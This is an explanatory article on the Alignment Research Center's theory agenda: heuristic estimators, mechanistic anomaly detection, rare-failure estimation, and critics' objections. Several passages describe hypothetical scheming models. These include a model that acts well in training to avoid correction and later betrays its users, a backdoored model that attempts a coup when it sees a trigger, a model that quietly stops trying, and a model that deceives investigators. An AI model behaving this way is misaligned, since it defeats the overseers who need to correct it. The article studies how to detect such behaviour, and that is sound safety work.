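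ARC's remaining money only has to fund its theory work. In 2024 it paid its president and four listed researchers about $1.1 million. The $3.3 million it had left at the end of that year would cover those salaries for about three years, or less time if it also had to cover other staff and overheads. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, more than three times ARC's entire income from 2022 to 2024.

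## How the theory agenda developed after 2022

After the ELK contest, ARC still had no training strategy that withstood ARC's own counterexamples. During 2022 it instead began trying to explain how a model's internal calculations produce its normal behaviour, and then check whether a new output has the same explanation. ARC has looked for such explanations ever since, but it has changed what it tries to explain first and how it would measure success.

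### The presumption of independence

Researchers don't expect to prove much about a network with billions of parameters, so ARC needed explanations weaker than proofs. Mathematicians often use arguments of this kind on questions they cannot settle. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) looked for formal rules behind the practice. They started from the assumption that two quantities are independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise.

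Half of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,200 are even, and a third are multiples of 3. If the two properties are independent, 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 of the numbers have both, or 200, which is exactly right. A quarter are multiples of 4, so assuming independence again gives 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 of the numbers, or 150, that are both even and multiples of 4. The true count is 300 because every multiple of 4 is even, and anyone who hears that argument will correct the estimate.

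A heuristic estimator would make such corrections by rule. It takes a quantity *X* and a set of arguments *π* and returns an estimate, *G*(*X* | *π*), which can change when someone adds an argument. The main open problem in 2022 was whether any estimator could accept the intuitively valid arguments without also accepting spurious ones. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explored the further requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

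ARC also relies on a conjecture it calls the no-coincidence principle, which holds that every surprising mathematical fact has a heuristic explanation not much longer than the statement of the fact. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because of doubts about the agenda, calls this principle dubious. His *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) gives the Hadamard conjecture as a possible counterexample. The conjecture concerns which sizes of square grid can be filled with +1s and −1s so that all the rows are perpendicular. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC's team could find no simple argument for it. ARC was therefore more or less committed to the view that the conjecture was false or that everyone had missed its explanation.

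ARC recommended these criticisms to its readers in May 2025, when *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (Hilton, 2025) linked to all three of Matolcsi's posts. By then, according to Matolcsi, ARC had set aside the general language for heuristic arguments to concentrate on neural networks.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

ARC wanted to use explanations to detect when a model makes a prediction for an unusual reason, as it described in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* in 2022. In the vault example, suppose the diamond stays in place in all the training cases. The normal explanation for the predicted footage might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms, so the picture stays the same from frame to frame. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture still stays the same, but for a different reason. A detector that compares each new prediction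 with the normal explanation could flag the theft even though the footage looks perfect.

ARC hoped this would also catch a model that behaves well in training only to avoid correction and later acts against its users. It proposed backdoors as a first test. A researcher secretly trains a model to misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger, and the detector has to recognise the triggered outputs. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, later tested a range of detectors. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

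Matolcsi's main objection is that a harmless new situation can look just like tampering. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), Matolcsi imagines a thief who tries to steal a diamond with a swarm of tiny robots. The AI defeats them with its own swarm. This keeps the diamond safe in a way that never appeared in the training data, so the detector may raise a false alarm. Matolcsi expected even a new type of drill to cause false alarms, while others at ARC thought it would take something stranger.

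ARC's proposed answer was that tampering is fragile. If an AI has faked the picture on two cameras, removing half of its actions will leave one showing the diamond and the other an empty pedestal. Removing half of an honest AI's actions might let the thief win, but the cameras would still agree. Matolcsi liked the idea but raised a problem that ARC had no solution to. A thief can tamper with cameras too, so an honest AI that defends both cameras would look like it was tampering, since removing half of its defence leaves one camera exposed.

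The reverse problem is a missed alarm, which could happen if a scheming model always does whatever best serves its long-term goal. Such a model would behave well in training and later betray its users for arguably the same reason.

### Why sampling misses rare failures

ARC also plans to use explanations to estimate how often a model will do something disastrous. The ordinary method is to run the model many times and count the failures. If a model fails once in a billion uses, about 99.9% of million-run tests will contain no failures, but a service that handles a billion requests a day would average one failure daily. After a test with no failures, the developer can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below about three in a million.

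An estimate based on how the model works could cover rarer failures. Suppose the failure requires three internal conditions, each of which occurs once in a thousand runs, often enough to study separately. If they are independent, the failure rate is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion. If an analysis of the weights shows that two of the conditions always occur together, the estimate rises to one in a million. The estimate is not a guaranteed upper limit, and it could be wrong if the analysis misses a connection between the conditions.

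In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several methods for estimating how often a small language model, given random inputs, would choose a particular next token (a word or fragment of a word). The models had one, two or four layers, and the inputs were of eight kinds, including strings of hexadecimal characters and jumbled English words. Wu and Hilton ran each model about 4.3 billion times per kind of input to measure the true rates, and picked tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method had to estimate these rates using only 65,536 runs.

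Two of the methods used importance sampling. They search for inputs that make the token more likely, sample those more often, and correct for the difference. If an input is 1,000 times as common in the new sample as in the original distribution, for example, each hit on it counts for a thousandth. The other two methods fitted a distribution to the model's internal or output values and extended it to cases too rare to observe. The more sophisticated of these, quadratic logit decomposition, works in three steps:

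1. Record the model's internal values just before it picks a token, for many inputs.
2. Split each record into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample.
3. Presume that the parts are independent, combine every first part with every second part, and count how many combinations would produce the token.

With 65,536 records, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial samples. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than both importance sampling methods. The simpler method of extending a distribution was barely better than guessing the same number for every token. Matolcsi fairly describes the paper as a negative result for ARC's approach. A later paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), identifies one likely source of error. Uncorrelated parts need not be independent, so combining them freely can bias the estimate.

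Wu and Hilton remained interested in the weaker method because importance sampling has to find an input that causes the failure, which is sometimes practically impossible. For example, a cryptographic hash function turns any input into a scrambled string of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen string. But it is easy to estimate how often that string will appear by treating the output as random. An estimate that needs no example of the failure would also give developers a new way to train models, whereas training against failures found by search is close to what they already do.

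In *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), Matolcsi doubts that such estimates can work for realistic systems. One example is a model that misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. If each property appears in two of every 10,000 prompts and the three are independent, all three occur together in about eight prompts per trillion. But unkind prompts may well tend to be untrue too, and that correlation exists in the world, not in the model's weights. ARC usually answered that its estimates need only be as good as what the model itself knows. Matolcsi tried for a year to understand what that meant, but did not succeed.

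A second case is a model that waits for a signal, such as the prime factors of an enormous number, before attempting a coup. A test distribution built in advance would give the right factors almost no probability, so even a perfect estimate of the probability of a coup would be too small to influence training. ARC acknowledged the problem and expected to need more sophisticated methods.

### The matching sampling principle

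In 2025 ARC adopted a more testable goal. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any architecture and degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that architecture. ARC could check whether it had fallen short for a given type of network by giving both methods the same amount of computation and comparing their errors.

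In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, published in June 2026, ARC researcher Michael Winer acknowledges that ARC has no precise definition of "mechanistic". The working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Winer illustrates it with the problem of finding an average over the whole numbers up to about a billion, where each number with an even number of prime factors counts as +1 and every other number counts as −1.

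Suppose a check of 1,000 random numbers finds 520 of the first kind and 480 of the second, a difference of 40. Sampling estimates the average as 40/1,000, or 0.04, because it treats the unchecked numbers as similar to the checked ones. A mechanistic estimator starts with a reason to expect the two kinds to balance and treats the numbers as unrelated, so its estimate for the unchecked numbers stays at zero. It therefore divides 40 by a billion, which gives a result much closer to the truth in this case. If the numbers were related, ARC would expect some argument to explain why, and the estimator could use that argument.

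The strongest result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights and then applies a fixed function to each result. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the average output of such networks over random inputs when their weights are random. The method uses each network's own weights but doesn't run any inputs through the network.

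Their method tracks the distribution of values from layer to layer. Suppose a unit replaces negative inputs with zero, and its inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A formula gives its average output, about 0.40, without sampling. In later layers the values no longer follow an exact bell curve, so the method also tracks numbers called cumulants. The first cumulants are the means and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more cumulants takes more computation but gives a more accurate estimate in wide enough networks. With *n* units per layer, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/*n*² if the method tracks cumulants up to the second order, and 1/*n*³ if it tracks them up to the third.

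Wu and colleagues proved that at high precision their best version takes time proportional to *n*/*ε*² to reach a typical error of *ε*, while sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/*ε*². The proof covers polynomial functions and a fixed number of layers. In experiments with 256 units per layer and the more common function described above, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

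The method also estimated the probabilities of rare events well, with a relative error below 30% for probabilities near two in a million, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. With that much computation, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero. Wu and colleagues then used their estimates to train a small network to copy another, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect this is because the method has good guarantees only for random networks, and training makes a network less random.

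The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project helped fund this work, so ARC had at least one new funder after its 2024 accounts. ARC has also invited outsiders to improve its estimators through a contest with the competition platform AIcrowd.

### From random networks to a trained AI

Winer's post sets out how ARC hopes to get from these results to an aligned AI:

1. Watch a model's training and detect structure as the model acquires it.
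2. Turn that structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator.
3. Use the estimator, with a description of the inputs the model will meet, to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.
4. Train the model to lower that estimate.

ARC wants to watch the training because a finished model might be unreadable. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. If a model's workings could be hidden equally well in its weights, analysing them after training would be hopeless. An observer who recorded each piece of structure as it appeared might avoid this problem. Matolcsi points out that a company might keep building on an old base model whose training ARC never saw, and ARC may then have to ask the company to start from scratch.

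Only a small part of the plan exists.

| What ARC needs | State in mid-2026, according to Winer |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimators for many kinds of network | Working for random multilayer perceptrons; each new architecture still teaches ARC something important |
| A way to find structure and turn it into advice | No non-trivial example that ARC fully understands |
| A way to handle real-world inputs | Little work so far, but now a set of well-defined technical questions |
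| A definition of good behaviour to train towards | The most neglected part |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection (optional) | On the back burner; nobody has stated it as a precise conjecture |

The second row matters most because anything a model has learned is structure. Winer says that continued failure to find good examples would be "a huge red flag".

Matolcsi's deepest objection concerns which facts an explanation can leave unexplained. A language model given "Barack" will often continue with "Obama" because the two names go together in the training data, and nothing inside the model explains why they do. An explanation has to accept some facts of this kind. But if it can also accept "the model behaves well when asked" as a basic fact, it will miss a model that behaves well only as a strategy. It also can't try to explain everything. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the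 Moon orbits the Earth without having learned any theory that connects them, and a search for explanations could use up its whole budget rediscovering the theory of gravity.

In 2025 an ARC researcher replied that a framework for explaining neural networks would be useful even without the full plan, but conceded that no realistic application could avoid this question. In 2026 ARC gave a bolder answer, in a comment evidently by Christiano, saying it would now explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system and accept basic facts without explanation only if they were about the data. For instance, ARC should be able to work out from a chess program and the rules how much the program's chances fall when it loses its queen. ARC would also prefer the facts about the data to be simple, such as "Obama follows Barack". A claim like "this model always behaves well" is about as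 complicated as the model.

This position is clearer, and it removes the need to decide which parts of a model to explain. It also makes the task larger, as the commenter acknowledged. Matolcsi thanked the commenter for the update but by then felt too far from the work to assess it.

### Christiano's return and the odds of success

Christiano moved to the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 and served as technical lead there and at its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Hilton led ARC as president. Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, apparently in late summer, and Hilton stayed as vice-president of research. In September, Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. According to the foundation, the seat comes with a place on the committee that oversees safety across OpenAI and a non-voting place on the company's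 board. Christiano also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but takes no part there in OpenAI matters or model evaluations.

After returning, Christiano estimated a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods would break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and presented ARC as a backup for that case. The plan depends on two assumptions: that everything a computer does has a good explanation, and that finding one is not much harder than training the model was. Christiano thinks the first is very likely but gives the second less than even odds.

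Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. In 2025, Matolcsi had put the chance at roughly zero and reported that people at ARC usually said 10–20%. Christiano estimated that the next few years of ARC's work would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent of its current level, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He thought there was a significant chance that ARC would find out within 6 to 12 months if the approach is going to fail.

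Several readers questioned the case. One asked how existing methods could have a 70–80% chance of lasting when current models already aren't aligned with what people want. Christiano answered that by "break down" he meant that developers could no longer get competitive work from an AI without it taking over. He added that a takeover could still happen if methods that work in principle were implemented poorly. The reader still doubted that current methods, which they saw as mostly adjusting rewards, had much chance of scaling.

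Another critic objected that alignment is a relation between a model, the people it serves and their circumstances, so even a complete account of the model's calculations would not show which actions serve those people well. Christiano conceded part of this in a reply to someone else, saying that ARC was working first on quantities with exact definitions and that its ideas for pointing to things like "the diamond is really there" were far from complete.

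A third reader asked how an explanation that no human can read could be used to detect that a chess program had stopped trying to win. Christiano said that the estimator would never report a lack of effort, but would estimate a lower chance of the program winning those games. Similarly, if a model began a takeover, the estimator could estimate a higher chance that an investigation would find something terribly wrong. That would not help if the model could also deceive the investigators.

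Christiano also said that ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks, including the tiny ones in its AlgZoo collection, and that explaining those would be a major milestone.
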